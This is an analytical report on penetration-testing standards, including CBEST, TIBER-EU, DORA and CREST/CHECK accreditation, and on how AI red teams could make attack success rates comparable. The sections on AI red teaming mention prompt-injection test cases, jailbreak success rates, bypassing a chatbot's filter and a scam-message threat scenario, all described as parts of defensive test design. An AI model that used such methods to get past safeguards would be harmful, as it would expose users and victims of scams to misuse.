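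None of the 32 providers followed a single published methodology; all described in-house methods that drew on public documents. Sixteen mentioned OWASP, ten OSSTMM, six PTES and three NIST. These figures probably overstate how closely companies followed the documents. Only three people named OWASP's testing guide, and the others referred to OWASP in general terms. One provider described the company's method as "a combination of everybody's" and another as "whatever's available". Knowles and colleagues suspected that some interviewees mainly wanted to show that they had outside influences. Three of the providers had worked on PTES, which may have raised its count.

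The companies disagreed even about whether a penetration test should include breaking in, so a client could buy a "penetration test" from two companies and only one might attempt an attack. Some did not exploit weaknesses by default. They might type an apostrophe into a web form and stop once the database returned an error, which suggests that an attacker could insert commands. One company wrote scenarios and judged "on the balance of probability" whether an attack would work. In other tests, the client gave the testers a login and asked them to continue as if they had already broken in.

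Providers said they did not want a fixed method because they wanted to tailor each test to the client and doubted that a formal standard could keep up with a fast-changing field. Some saw little benefit in another high-level document when so much guidance was already public. A few suggested standardising the method, but mostly as an option they would accept if forced to standardise.

Providers' experience with OWASP's *Application Security Verification Standard*, which sets out how to assess a web application's security controls, shows some of the practical obstacles to a shared test procedure. Few providers had heard of it, and the two who had tested against it did so because a client asked. One thought that even experienced testers could not meet its requirements in the time clients were willing to pay for. Another did not use it but called it "good as a sales tool". A third blamed the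 buyers and predicted that the whole industry would adopt the standard if clients demanded it.

Providers also had a commercial interest in staying different from one another, and many regarded their own ways of scoring weaknesses as part of what they sold. Only nine said their reports included a proof of concept, such as a command the client could run to see the weakness and later to check the repair. Most offered a paid retest instead, and one provider called leaving out this detail a "business decision". Some resistance to a common method may therefore have come from technical judgement and some from a wish to avoid direct comparison, but the interviews do not show how much came from each.

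### Standards for the start and end of a test

Knowles and colleagues concluded that the market needed standards for the work before and after the attack, rather than for the attack itself. They recommended common terms for the different kinds of test, guidelines for reports, and guidance on using test results as evidence in a wider security audit.

The researchers put defining terms first because clients could not tell what they were buying. A standard definition of "penetration test" would set a minimum for anything sold under that name and leave companies free to add to it. Eighteen providers and five clients supported the idea, although the researchers did not have time to ask everyone. One supporter conceded that the first definitions might be wrong but wanted "a stake in the ground". Another provider worried that overly rigid levels of testing might make clients pay for parts they did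 not need.

Clients complained about reports too, and larger clients saw more variation in quality than smaller ones. Almost all reports had a section for managers and a technical section, but the contents differed. Only seven providers said they included any root-cause analysis. Providers also scored weaknesses differently, so clients struggled to track their own progress or compare one provider's results with another's. The researchers recommended good-practice guidelines instead of a compulsory template, because providers would probably have opposed one.

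The study did not recommend a formal standard for scoping, the step at which client and provider agree what the test will cover. Providers already scoped tests in much the same way, usually with a questionnaire followed by a written proposal. But the interviews revealed an incentive to narrow the scope, which a common process could not remove. UK public bodies needed a test under the government's CHECK scheme before they could join a shared government network, and bad findings could count against them. Several clients believed that other organisations were narrowing their tests to reduce the risk of bad findings, and two CHECK providers had heard the same. One client preferred a broad test, which cost less than buying a narrow compulsory test and a separate voluntary one. However, a broad test could expose more problems and make the organisation look worse than its peers.

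This evidence is second-hand, since nobody in the study admitted to narrowing a scope. But the incentive is easy to see, and narrowing the scope would undermine a comparison even if every tester followed the same method. An organisation that excluded its most fragile systems would get a better report than one that had everything tested.

The study's conclusions partly reflect its design. The researchers knew that the industry was hostile to technical standards, so they chose from the start to focus on other parts of the process. They therefore have good evidence that providers did not want a common method, but little evidence on whether one would have made results more consistent. BSI also develops and sells standards, so it had an interest in finding a need for them. The same researchers made the same three recommendations in a 2015 report for BSI, *Analysis and recommendations for standardization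 in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment*. At a workshop that July, participants said that a national standard would need the explicit support of CREST and the government agency that ran CHECK.

Later evidence is more limited but supports the same conclusion. In 2020, Albrecht and Jensen wanted to show how widely testers used OSSTMM, but they found usage hard to assess and cited the count of ten from the 2015 report. The common CREST standard that Wedgbury and colleagues described in 2023 suggests some movement towards shared requirements since the interviews, but not towards a shared method of attack.

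Organisations can also apply the same written standard differently. Cyber Essentials, a UK certificate for basic security, began in 2014 with one set of requirements, but the bodies that ran it soon adapted them. CREST required an external vulnerability scan for the basic certificate, while other bodies accepted a self-assessment form, so two businesses could hold the same certificate after different checks.

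### Written procedures for AI red teaming

AI red teams are at an earlier stage because many have no shared document to deviate from. Several organisations have begun to write general guidance. For Firms A and B, the main test of each document is whether two teams following it would do the same things.

OWASP published a guide to red teaming generative AI in January 2025. It divides the work into four areas: the model, its implementation (including the filters around it), the surrounding infrastructure, and the behaviour of the whole system in use. Like PTES, the guide helps a team avoid forgetting a major part of the job. But two teams could cover all four areas with different attack goals, numbers of attempts and judges, and their success rates would not be comparable.

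NIST's advice on testing AI agents for hijacking deals more directly with measurement. Two teams that followed it would produce results in a similar form, but they might run different attacks, because an attack written for a particular system depends on the skill of whoever writes it. A less skilled team following the same advice could report a much lower success rate than the 81% that NIST's best new attack achieved.

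The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have also opened a project on AI red teaming, as part 7 of their 42119 series on testing AI. Experience in penetration testing suggests that starting such work may not soon produce a standard. In May 2010, Herzog, who led the OSSTMM project, announced in *The New ISO Hacking Standard* that national standards bodies had extended their talks about OSSTMM at a meeting in Malaysia. Six years later, Knowles and colleagues reported that an ISO/IEC subcommittee was still considering a standard for penetration-testing methods and that none had been published or was in development.

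A finished standard that listed only stages would not help Firms A and B much. To get comparable rates, they would need instructions for individual tests, like OWASP's numbered web tests but more detailed. One entry might specify an email containing a hidden instruction, the file that the AI assistant must not send, the attack software and its settings, a limit of 25 attempts, and written criteria for judging whether the attack succeeded. The entry would also need a version number, because changing any of these details could change the result.

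Software can enforce such instructions more reliably than a document can. Sinha and colleagues recommend building logging and reproducibility into red-teaming tools. They write that security testers have well-maintained collections of attack programs, such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, while AI red teams rely largely on research code that often receives no regular maintenance and leaves out much of the software around the model. Two teams that ran the same version of a good tool with the same settings would at least send the same opening requests.

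The IPv6 problem is probably worse here, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks and a developer can train a model on any test it has seen. Firms A and B could both run a fixed set of attacks for the comparison, then give their testers time to look for failures that the set does not cover. They would report those failures separately from the success rate, which would otherwise depend on how each team had used that time.

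### Whether security procedures suit AI

Sinha and colleagues argue for adopting the practices of security red teaming mainly because of how attackers behave. An AI product usually consists of a model inside layers of ordinary software, and an attacker will target whichever part is weakest. A team that tests only the model could miss an easy route through the software that connects the model to a database. Parts that are safe on their own can also be dangerous when combined, and good controls can make a system secure even if its parts are not. On this view, the success rate of attacks on a model is a poor guide to the security of the product.

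They also want AI teams to copy the agreements used in security tests, called rules of engagement. These set the scope and the threat model, protect testers from legal action, and settle who will learn about the findings and when. Sinha and colleagues describe a case without good coordination, in which researchers found a way to extract training data from models and reported it to OpenAI. OpenAI fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

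Some opponents of this transfer have proposed separate centres for reporting AI weaknesses and separate reward programmes for people who find them. For anyone writing a shared procedure, the two most important differences between AI and other software are that AI models respond unpredictably and that people disagree about what counts as harm.

A penetration tester who breaks into a server can usually give the client a command that will normally work until someone repairs the server, but an attack on an AI model may work once in 200 attempts. The seven PTES stages don't cover how often to repeat an attack or how to combine the outcomes, because penetration testers seldom need to know. Sinha and colleagues partly accept this objection. They recommend that security teams adopt randomised testing and develop methods for finding rare failures, which amounts to adding a statistical step to the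 older procedure.

A bank and its testers can usually agree on whether the testers reached the payment system, but they may not agree on whether a chatbot's advice about a political campaign was harmful, as the borderline requests in *JailbreakRadar* showed. Sinha and colleagues suggest consulting specialists, such as psychologists for harm to mental health and chemists for weapons. Specialists would make better-informed decisions, but two panels could still judge the same output differently, so the procedure would also need written success criteria.

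Sinha and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that many AI weaknesses have no known fix. They propose treating AI weaknesses much as security teams treat long-standing flaws in computer systems, by recording each general type of weakness separately from its individual instances. Security teams have lived for years with Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and with an insecure protocol that directs internet traffic and is too entrenched to replace. They block particular attacks where they can and add layers of defence around the rest. Recording types and instances separately would also help two teams decide whether they had found the same problem.

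The case for borrowing procedures from security testing is weaker when the goal is comparable results. Sinha and colleagues offer AI teams the "well-tested structure" of security red teaming and hope that it will lead to repeatable tests. They argue from the literature and do not test whether the structure makes AI teams' results more consistent. The interviews by Knowles and colleagues give some reason for doubt, because penetration testers had several such structures and mixed them as they pleased, which left clients unable to compare results. Borrowed procedures could make AI red teaming more realistic and better organised, but two teams using them could still report very different success rates for the same model.

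Copying the rules of engagement could also bring in the problem that CHECK clients described. Sinha and colleagues propose that the organisation under test define the scope and the threats, and that the red team prioritise that organisation's goals. This is reasonable for a company that would suffer most of the harm from a break-in. But many of the harms from an AI model fall on its users or on strangers, and a developer that expects penalties or bad publicity has a reason to leave out the most awkward harms. If Firms A and B want comparable results, neither can be free to shorten the list of harms on its own.

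## Choosing attack scenarios under a regulator's supervision

When a regulator orders a threat-led penetration test, it has a say alongside the bank in what the testers will attack. An outside company produces threat intelligence, which is information about who is likely to attack the bank, what they want and how they operate.

CBEST was the first scheme of this kind, according to CREST's *What is CTI* (2024). CREST also lists two later schemes, STAR for organisations in any sector and STAR-FS for smaller UK financial firms. TIBER-EU is the equivalent in the European Union, where much of the process is now law.

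### The four phases of a CBEST test

The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* divides a test into four phases. Their indicative lengths add up to 34 weeks, but an average project takes nine to twelve months.

| Phase | Indicative length | Main documents | Who writes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 6 weeks | Scope Specification | The bank, starting from services the regulator names |
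| Threat intelligence | 10 weeks | Targeting Report and Threat Intelligence Report | The intelligence provider |
| Penetration testing | 14 weeks | Penetration Test Plan and Penetration Test Report | The testers |
| Closure | 4 weeks | Remediation Plan | The bank |

Suppose the regulator chooses to have a bank tested that handles everyday payments for millions of households. According to the Bank of England, regulators can also request a test after an incident, and a firm can ask for one itself. The bank has 40 working days to respond to the notification letter. It sets up a control group of a few senior employees, who run the test and are the only staff who know about it.

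The regulator then names the important business services to test, meaning services whose disruption could threaten financial stability, the bank's soundness or its customers. Here it names payments. The control group proposes the computer systems to include and justifies its choice by assessing the impact of an attack on each. The regulator and the control group agree on the "compromise actions" that the testers will attempt, such as altering payment records or gaining the ability to halt payments. A senior executive at the bank signs the resulting Scope Specification.

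Next, the bank hires an accredited intelligence provider and an accredited penetration-testing company. Its contracts with them must let the regulator see both draft and final reports. Both suppliers are responsible for telling the regulator if they suspect the bank of leaving vulnerable systems out of the scope, warning its defenders or pressing for a favourable report. This rule addresses the narrowing of scope that clients of the CHECK scheme described to Knowles and colleagues, although it relies on companies reporting the client that pays them.

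The bank gives the intelligence provider an overview of its systems, its own assessment of the threats and details of recent attacks. Without this help the provider would be at a disadvantage, because it has only a few weeks and must obey the law, while a real attacker may prepare for months and ignore it.

The provider writes two reports. The Targeting Report describes the bank as an attacker would see it, including exposed servers and leaked documents. The Threat Intelligence Report profiles the most likely attackers and sets out scenarios in which they might attack the bank. The scenarios are fictional but draw on real attacks, and the Bank of England asks for probable scenarios rather than theoretically possible ones. The provider should consider malicious insiders and attacks through suppliers in every test, so one scenario for the payments bank might involve a criminal group that bribes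 an employee.

The testers turn these scenarios into a draft Penetration Test Plan and have to show which scenario and which system each step relates to. The Bank calls this link the "golden thread". The regulator, the control group and both suppliers discuss the documents at a three-hour workshop, and the intelligence reports become final only after the provider has dealt with the regulator's comments.

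If the provider discovers a serious weakness before the attack begins, it must tell the control group at once, and the bank may repair the weakness immediately. The testers can then simulate the weakness during the attack so that the early repair does not put them at a disadvantage. If they do, their results partly reflect the bank as it was before the repair.

During the attack, the testers try to capture "flags", which are agreed objectives such as reaching a particular payment database. Their plan gives the expected result of each step and says when they may ask for help. They usually update the control group and the regulator every week. If they make slow progress and the regulator agrees, the bank can give them access to the next stage, and the testers record this help in their report. In a destructive attack, the bank may stop them once they reach the point where they could do the damage.

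Two assessments take place only after the attack, because earlier questions from outsiders would alert the staff. The testers grade how well the bank detected and responded to the attack, partly by interviewing the defenders. The intelligence provider grades the bank's own threat-intelligence team, which is optional in STAR-FS, according to the Bank of England's *STAR-FS Threat Intelligence Maturity Assessment Guide* (2024). At a review workshop, the testers show how far they got in each scenario and estimate what they could have achieved with more time.

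CBEST has no pass mark. In the closure phase, the bank writes a Remediation Plan and revises it with the regulator, which then monitors the repairs for six to twelve months or longer.

### How TIBER-EU divides the work

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (revised January 2025) has three phases: preparation, testing and closure. Central banks and other authorities choose whether to adopt it and can adapt it to national conditions if they keep its mandatory requirements. Its roles resemble those in CBEST, but the authority has a different relationship with the bank.

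Each test has a test manager from a specialist team at the authority. The ECB strongly encourages authorities not to let members of this team supervise the bank during the test, so that the bank can treat the test as a chance to learn. In CBEST, by contrast, supervisors are part of the regulator's team, and the regulator uses the results to form a view of the bank's security.

The test manager can still invalidate the test if someone cheats, breaks its secrecy or fails to meet the framework's requirements. The bank may continue the test for its own benefit, but the authority will not certify the result and other authorities will not recognise it.

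The bank also has more say over the scope than it does under CBEST. Its control team, the equivalent of CBEST's control group, selects the critical or important functions to test, normally no more than ten, and explains why it leaves any out. The test manager then validates the selection.

Under TIBER-EU, an external intelligence provider proposes a broad set of scenarios, and the head of the control team selects at least three after consulting the test manager and the testers, called the red team. Together, the selected scenarios must cover an interruption of service, data tampering and a loss of confidentiality. One may be a "scenario-X", which does not require evidence of a current threat. The provider might use it for a technique that experts expect but nobody has yet seen.

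The bank's defenders, known as the blue team, must not know about the test. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which turns much of TIBER-EU into law, explains that staff who knew would probably be more alert than on a normal working day, which would alter the outcome. If a defender detects the testers, the control team looks for a way to continue in secret. As a last resort, the red and blue teams can finish the test together.

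Under TIBER-EU, testers who get stuck can receive a "leg-up", such as a login, access to an internal network or information about a target. The control team prepares leg-ups in advance, and the control team and test manager both approve any that were not in the plan. The testers log each one. A leg-up should not hand over a flag or switch off a security control. The ECB says banks learn more from a test when they share more relevant information, but the information must be something an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and no legal limits.

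After the attack, the red team has four weeks to write its report. The defenders then write their own, comparing the attacks they detected with what the red team did. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, both teams replay it step by step. They discuss why each step worked or failed and what the red team could have done with more time. A further joint exercise, called purple teaming, lets them explore alternative attacks and anything they could not test before. CBEST provides for interviews with the defenders but not for a joint replay of this kind.

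### What EU law requires

Articles 26 and 27 of the European Union's DORA require institutions that authorities select to run a threat-led test at least every three years, though an authority can ask a particular institution to test more or less often. The test must cover several or all of the institution's critical or important functions and run on the live systems that support them, and the authority validates the scope. Systems that support these functions also need appropriate testing every year, such as a scan or an ordinary penetration test.

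The Delegated Regulation, in force since July 2025, applies by default to systemically important banks, the largest payment companies and insurers, and central parts of the market such as major exchanges. Authorities can exempt any of these institutions whose risks do not justify a test, and they can add others.

The European Commission also made these parts of the process binding:

- at least three scenarios, of which no more than one may be a forward-looking scenario without evidence of a current threat
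- an attack phase of at least 12 weeks, and longer if the scope requires it
- progress reports from the testers at least once a week
- a red-team report within four weeks of the end of the attack, and a blue-team report and joint replay within ten.

An institution can use TIBER-EU to meet these rules, but it has to meet them even if its country has not adopted the framework.

### Why tailored tests are hard to compare

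If testers capture two of three flags at the payments bank and one of three at an investment bank, the investment bank may not be more secure. Its testers may have imitated a more capable attacker, aimed at a better-protected system or received less help. The ECB also tells testers not to treat a scenario as a fixed playbook and to look for another route when one fails, so some of the difference could come from the testers' ingenuity.

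A bank will have trouble comparing even its own results over time, because the control team may consider past scenarios when choosing new ones and the threats will have changed. If the payments bank loses two flags in one test and one three years later, it may have improved or faced an easier attack.

Regulators could reduce these differences by running the same scenario at every bank, but an investment bank would learn little about its own risks from an attack on household payments, and some banks would not even have the system under attack. Banks tested later might also learn the scenario in advance. CBEST and TIBER-EU are designed to help each institution find and repair its own weaknesses, even though this makes their results hard to compare.

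The two schemes do standardise a good deal of the work around the attack.

| Part of the test | What the rules fix | What differs between banks |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Who runs, approves, researches and carries out the test | The people and companies involved |
| Scope | Important services on live systems, with the authority's approval | Which services and systems |
| Scenarios | Evidence about real threats; at least three scenarios in the EU | The attacker, the target and the route |
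| Attack | Regular updates; at least 12 weeks in the EU | Techniques, total effort and order of steps |
| Help for testers | Approval and a written record | How much help and at what stage |
| Reports | Minimum contents and deadlines | The findings |

The standardised parts give a reader some reason to trust each test, because an outside authority checked the scope and the scenarios. Two tests still don't measure the same quantity, since the target, the attacker and the effort all vary. Test managers may also apply the rules differently in practice, with one accepting an undemanding scenario that another would reject.

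### One scenario for two AI models

Firms A and B could borrow the golden thread from CBEST and trace every attack goal back to a documented threat. To compare their results, though, they would have to use the same threat model instead of writing one each. It might look like this invented example:

| Element | Shared threat model |
|---|---|
| Actor | A small criminal group that runs investment scams and has no training in machine learning |
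| Goal | Messages that would persuade retired people to move their savings into a fake fund |
| Access | Whatever a new customer can obtain with a payment card |
| Resources | Two people, ten working days, $1,000 and jailbreaks that are already public |

Suppose Firm A sells a chatbot and closes accounts that look suspicious. Firm B sells direct access to its model and, for a fee, lets customers train their own version. The threat model fixes choices that each team of testers might otherwise make differently. If Firm A closes its testers' accounts, they have to pay for new ones out of the $1,000. Firm B's testers are not allowed to train a custom version, because the imagined criminals lack the skill. A more expert actor could train one and might succeed far more often.

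The two firms would have to decide what equal access means. Under this threat model, each team gets whatever access a customer would get, so the results describe the products, including their safeguards. If both teams instead used identical tools with no filters or account checks, the results would reflect the models themselves more closely. A customer choosing between the products would probably want the first kind of test, while a company planning to build its own safeguards around one of the models might prefer the second.

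The threat model supplies most of the attack conditions, but the firms would still need a shared list of attack goals, a rule for combining attempts and written success criteria. For instance, they might count a response as a success only if it contains a message the criminals could send, not if it gives general information about how scams work.

They would also need a rule about helping testers who get stuck. For example, Firm A might have a filter that blocks suspicious requests before they reach the model. If its testers get past the filter on 10 of 100 goals, and the model produces a usable scam message for 5 of those, the attack success rate for the whole product is 5%. Firm B might have no filter and a model that fails on 20 of the 100 goals.

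Suppose Firm A lets its testers bypass the filter. If the model is as weak on the other 90 goals as on the first 10, it will fail on about 50% of all the goals. Firm A would look much worse than Firm B, even though scammers would succeed less often against its actual product. TIBER-EU would not allow this, since it amounts to switching off a security control. Bypassing the filter could still be useful in an AI test, because it shows how much Firm A depends on the filter. The firm should report the 5% and 50% separately and use only the 5% to compare the two products.

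If Firm A's misuse-detection team knows which accounts belong to the testers, it may watch those accounts closely or ignore them, and either would change the result. A small control group could arrange the test without telling the team. Afterwards, the testers and the team could review the logs together, as in a TIBER-EU replay, to see which attacks set off an alert.

The timetable would need to change more than the roles. A developer might replace a model several times during the three years between a bank's tests, or even during the nine to twelve months of a single CBEST project. Firms A and B would therefore need to prepare the threat model and attack goals before a new model arrived. They could reuse the threat model for each release and repeat only the attack and the scoring.

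### A common core and a tailored part

Under TIBER-EU, the ECB recommends that each country produce a Generic Threat Landscape report, which describes the main attackers and common weaknesses in its financial sector. Intelligence providers use it as a starting point for their reports on individual banks. This saves work and may make those reports more consistent. But the national report is optional and does not determine the scenarios, so two providers could start from the same list of attackers and design very different tests.

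AI firms would have to use the same attack scenarios for their results to be comparable. A common core might contain five scenarios, each with a fixed threat model, attack goals, level of effort and scoring rule. Each firm would run all five and publish a separate rate for each, because an average could hide a poor result on one of them.

The common core would miss risks that are specific to one product. If Firm A's chatbot can make purchases, its testers should try to make it spend a customer's money. Firm B cannot run that scenario if its model can't make purchases, and giving Firm B a score of zero would be misleading. Each firm could add tailored scenarios and report them separately. A buyer could then compare the two firms on the core scenarios and learn about each product's particular risks from the tailored ones.

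Developers could train their models on a fixed core of attack scenarios. To prevent this, the organisers could publish the threat models but withhold the exact attack goals, and write new goals for each round. This would work only if the new goals were about as hard as the old ones. The organisers could check this by running both sets against a few unchanged models.

Under CBEST, the regulator names the services and the bank proposes the systems that support them. A similar division of roles could keep AI developers from choosing the core on their own. A public body could name the harms, and each developer could identify the products and features through which they might occur. Where no authority has the power to do this, the developers could ask an outside organisation to choose the core, but a developer that disliked the choice could withdraw.

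Testing the core also takes time away from the tailored part, where testers may be more likely to find something new. A firm that mainly wants to repair its product might reasonably give most of the time to tailored scenarios. A buyer or regulator comparing several firms would want a larger core.

### Who could supply threat intelligence on AI misuse

Banks have suffered attacks for decades, and an intelligence provider can draw on documented cases and on MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. Evidence about the misuse of AI is newer and more scattered, with four kinds of organisation each holding part of it.

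Developers have the most direct evidence of misuse because they can see what users ask their models to do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published accounts of misuse on their own services. These accounts can show that a kind of misuse has happened and sometimes how users did it. But developers can report only what they detect, so scenarios based on their reports may overrepresent careless attackers. Developers also decide what to publish, and one that looks harder for misuse may appear to have more of it. If people can download a model and run it on their own computers, its developer may have no records of how they use it.

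Security companies and banks see how attacks affect victims. They may be able to describe a scam in detail without knowing whether a model wrote the messages, or which one. Police and intelligence agencies can learn more about the people responsible, but they often cannot publish the evidence. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database are easier to check, but they depend heavily on press coverage, so they favour incidents that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting.

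None of these sources can reliably show how common each kind of misuse is. If one developer reports 40 scam operations and another reports 10, the difference may reflect their numbers of users, detection methods or definitions of an operation. The evidence may be enough to show that a scenario is realistic, but it is a poor basis for weighting scams four times as heavily as some other harm in an overall score.

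Independent threat intelligence is harder to arrange for AI than for banking. CBEST and TIBER-EU both require an intelligence provider from outside the bank, and that provider can get much of what it needs from other sources. With AI, the company under test may hold the best evidence. To address this, several developers could give the same outside provider confidential access to their misuse records. The provider could remove personal details, look for patterns across the companies and write the shared threat models. It would need common rules for collecting and judging evidence, similar to the best-practice standards in the Bank of England's *Understanding Cyber Threat Intelligence Operations*.

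The emphasis on evidence creates a more serious problem for rare and catastrophic harms. Many developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and the test is meant to help prevent such cases, so it can't wait until some have been documented. TIBER-EU limits forward-looking scenarios to one in three, which may suit banks because they face many known attacks. An AI test may need a higher share. The provider could support a forward-looking scenario with evidence about what models can do, what past attackers wanted and which obstacles stopped them, but its conclusions would depend more on expert judgement.

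The provider should therefore label each scenario in the core as observed misuse or expected misuse, and state the evidence for it. The scam scenario would count as observed misuse if investigators had documented similar cases, while a scenario about a new kind of weapon would count as expected misuse. Firms could measure attack success equally well for both, but readers could tell from the labels which rates concern attacks that people have already tried.

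## Accrediting the testers

Firms A and B could share a threat model, a list of attack goals and a written procedure and still report different rates because one hired better testers. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) shows how much testers can differ on a single target. The researchers gave ten security professionals the same instructions, the same kind of attack machine and access to a university network of about 8,000 computers and devices, and asked each to work for at least ten hours.

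Together the ten people found 49 different weaknesses that the researchers confirmed. Individuals found between 3 and 13, so even the most productive testers found only about a quarter of the total. Most of the group found the same two weaknesses, but usually only one or two people found each of the others. The size of the network explains some of this variation, and one of the strongest testers had studied it from outside before receiving the attack machine. Still, clients who hired different testers from this group would have received very different lists.

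### People, companies and laboratories

An outside body can assess a person, a company, or a laboratory's ability to carry out one defined test.

A certified person has passed an examination or a review of their experience. Certification bodies can follow an international standard, ISO/IEC 17024, and a national accreditation body can check that they do. In the UK that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). Its *Schedule of Accreditation* (2022) for CSA Group, for example, lets the company certify technicians and team leaders who measure emissions from chimneys.

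When a company applies for accreditation, the scheme's assessors look at how the company works, including its methods, staff, data handling and quality checks. If the company is accredited, a client knows that it is competent in general, but may not know who will do the test.

Laboratory accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 is narrower. The accreditation body assesses whether a laboratory can carry out particular tests, then lists the accredited tests in a public schedule. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for the accounting firm KPMG covers only testing at the locations it specifies. The standard requires laboratories to use suitable methods, assess the uncertainty in their results and, where possible, compare their results with those of other laboratories.

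| Who receives recognition | What a client learns | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The person reached a set level when assessed | Performance on the day and choice of attacks |
| A company | The company has suitable staff, methods and controls | Who does the test and how well |
| A laboratory, for one defined test | The laboratory can carry out that test competently | Anything outside the defined test |

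Laboratory accreditation comes closest to what Firms A and B need, but it depends on a precise test. BSI's *ISO/IEC 19896-2:2026* (2026) sets minimum knowledge and skills for people who test cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data. It can be specific because two other standards define the requirements those people check. An accreditation body could likewise assess whether a laboratory can run 100 fixed attack goals with 25 attempts each and a named judge. Two accredited laboratories should then get similar rates for the same model, but their accreditation would be weak evidence of how well their staff invent new attacks.

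Passing an assessment shows that a tester meets a minimum standard, but testers who meet it can still find different weaknesses. All ten people in the university test found at least one critical weakness, so a pass mark of one critical weakness would have passed everyone, even though the weaknesses they found overlapped very little.

### How CREST and CHECK assess testers

A company that wants CREST accreditation submits its policies, processes and procedures for the service it sells. According to CREST's *Company Complaints Handing Process*, members resubmit these documents every year and sign a binding code of conduct. CREST may also reassess a company in full every three years.

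CREST runs examinations for individuals, but a company can gain accreditation without employing anyone who has passed one. CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards* explains that assessors consider people's skills, experience and any qualifications. A client therefore cannot assume that the tester sent by an accredited company has a CREST qualification. CREST's *What's changing?* asks everyone who delivers an accredited service to register and sign the code of conduct, but lets them choose whether to give details of their training, examinations and experience.

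CHECK, the UK government's scheme, has stricter rules for individual testers. Under the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)'s *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), only people registered with the NCSC may join a test team. They need security clearance and a professional title in security testing from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body. Team leaders need a higher title than other members. Until November 2024, the NCSC relied on approved examinations rather than these titles.

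The CHECK standard also governs part of the test itself. On an infrastructure test, the team must map the network, identify the services running on it, look for weaknesses, exploit them and find out where the access leads. Requiring exploitation settles a question on which the companies Knowles and colleagues interviewed differed, since some did not break in by default. If a customer insists on an unsuitable test, the report must record the company's advice and the customer's decision. It must also explain any reduction in scope, so readers are more likely to notice if a customer has narrowed the test.

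CHECK teams can still interpret the standard differently, because it calls for "a realistic amount of time" and for tests of all "obvious" potential vulnerabilities. The NCSC can request reports and give feedback on them, so it sees how companies work for real customers as well as how they say they work. However, a reader can't tell from a report what the testers missed.

The same problem limits complaints, because a client may never learn that a tester missed something. If a client suspects poor work, CREST's *Complaints Handling Process* (2025) tells them to approach the company first. CREST will investigate as a last resort, but only if the tender or contract mentioned CREST. Both sides must agree to the process. CREST's head of governance compares the company's conduct with the code and the company's accreditation application, and can ask for documents and interviews. CREST expects to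 deal with most complaints within eight weeks.

Most investigations that uphold a complaint should end with corrective actions and deadlines. In serious cases CREST can remove the company, which may appeal to CREST's international council. Investigations are confidential, so other clients may never hear that a company did poor work. Even after a removal, CREST decides which outsiders to tell. The CHECK standard contains no complaints procedure, but it requires companies to seek customer feedback and send the NCSC an annual report.

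### What accreditation achieved

Accreditation has clearly affected procurement, because some public bodies and banks have had to use accredited testers. Its effect on testers' competence is harder to establish, because clients seldom compare two companies' results from testing the same system.

Accreditation also doesn't help a client choose between two accredited companies. When CREST announced its plan to register individuals, it reported "collective agreement" among its members that they needed to show clients more clearly what skills their companies had.

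In August 2020, a leak raised doubts about the examinations as well. Files from NCC Group, a large British testing company and CREST member, appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. According to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*, the files included step-by-step guidance on passing CREST examinations, and another account posted multiple-choice questions with answers.

CREST updated the affected examinations and appointed an investigator with no previous connection to CREST, NCC Group or the security industry. Muncaster reports in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* that the investigator interviewed 22 people and found that 25 of about 400 files were of concern. CREST concluded that some NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct and confidentiality agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. An employee had improperly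 discussed examinations, and someone else had written notes based on them. CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" as their employer. It imposed new security and process requirements but did not expel the company.

CREST saw no anomalies suggesting that NCC Group candidates had benefited, and PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* adds that nobody established who had posted the files. NCC Group (2021) accepted the requirements and stressed that the investigator had found no evidence that the company knew about or condoned the breaches. The lack of anomalies is only moderately reassuring, because a candidate who passed narrowly with leaked notes could have the same result as one who passed narrowly without them.

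CREST's inquiry into the case took a year, and CREST kept the investigator's full report confidential, which angered some security professionals, according to Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021). The chair of CREST's British branch, who was also a director of NCC Group, stepped aside from the inquiry. But a panel elected by CREST's member companies turned the findings into recommendations, so NCC Group's competitors and peers judged the case. Brian Honan, a security consultant quoted by Muncaster, argued that the industry needed stronger ways to hold individuals, companies and certification bodies to account.

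### CREST's two AI standards

In 2026 CREST extended its accreditation to AI with two standards that buyers could easily confuse. Simpson (2026), writing for CREST, announced the first in July. It covers how testing companies use AI in their own work, such as looking for weaknesses or drafting reports, and does not show whether they can attack a chatbot. One part deals with governance and oversight across the company, and another with the use of AI in penetration tests. The penetration-testing part is optional. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports that it falls under CREST's existing complaints and disciplinary processes. Ten companies had gained the accreditation by early September, according to Poireault (2026) in *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*.

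Under its August standard, Security Testing of AI, CREST examines a company's technical expertise, the competence of its individual testers, and its methods, governance, quality controls, tools, ways of identifying AI-specific risks, and evidence for its conclusions (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). Testing must consider the whole system, including the data the model can retrieve, its memory, the tools it can use, and any other software that acts on its output. Applicants must hold CREST's penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. They need not already be CREST members (Compare the Cloud, *Testing the testers*).

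The first four companies gained this accreditation in November: Capture The Bug (founded in New Zealand), Cyberis Reply and CyberLab (both from the UK), and Swarmnetics (from Singapore). *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade* (Salivio, 2026) points out that accrediting a tester does not secure the systems it tests.

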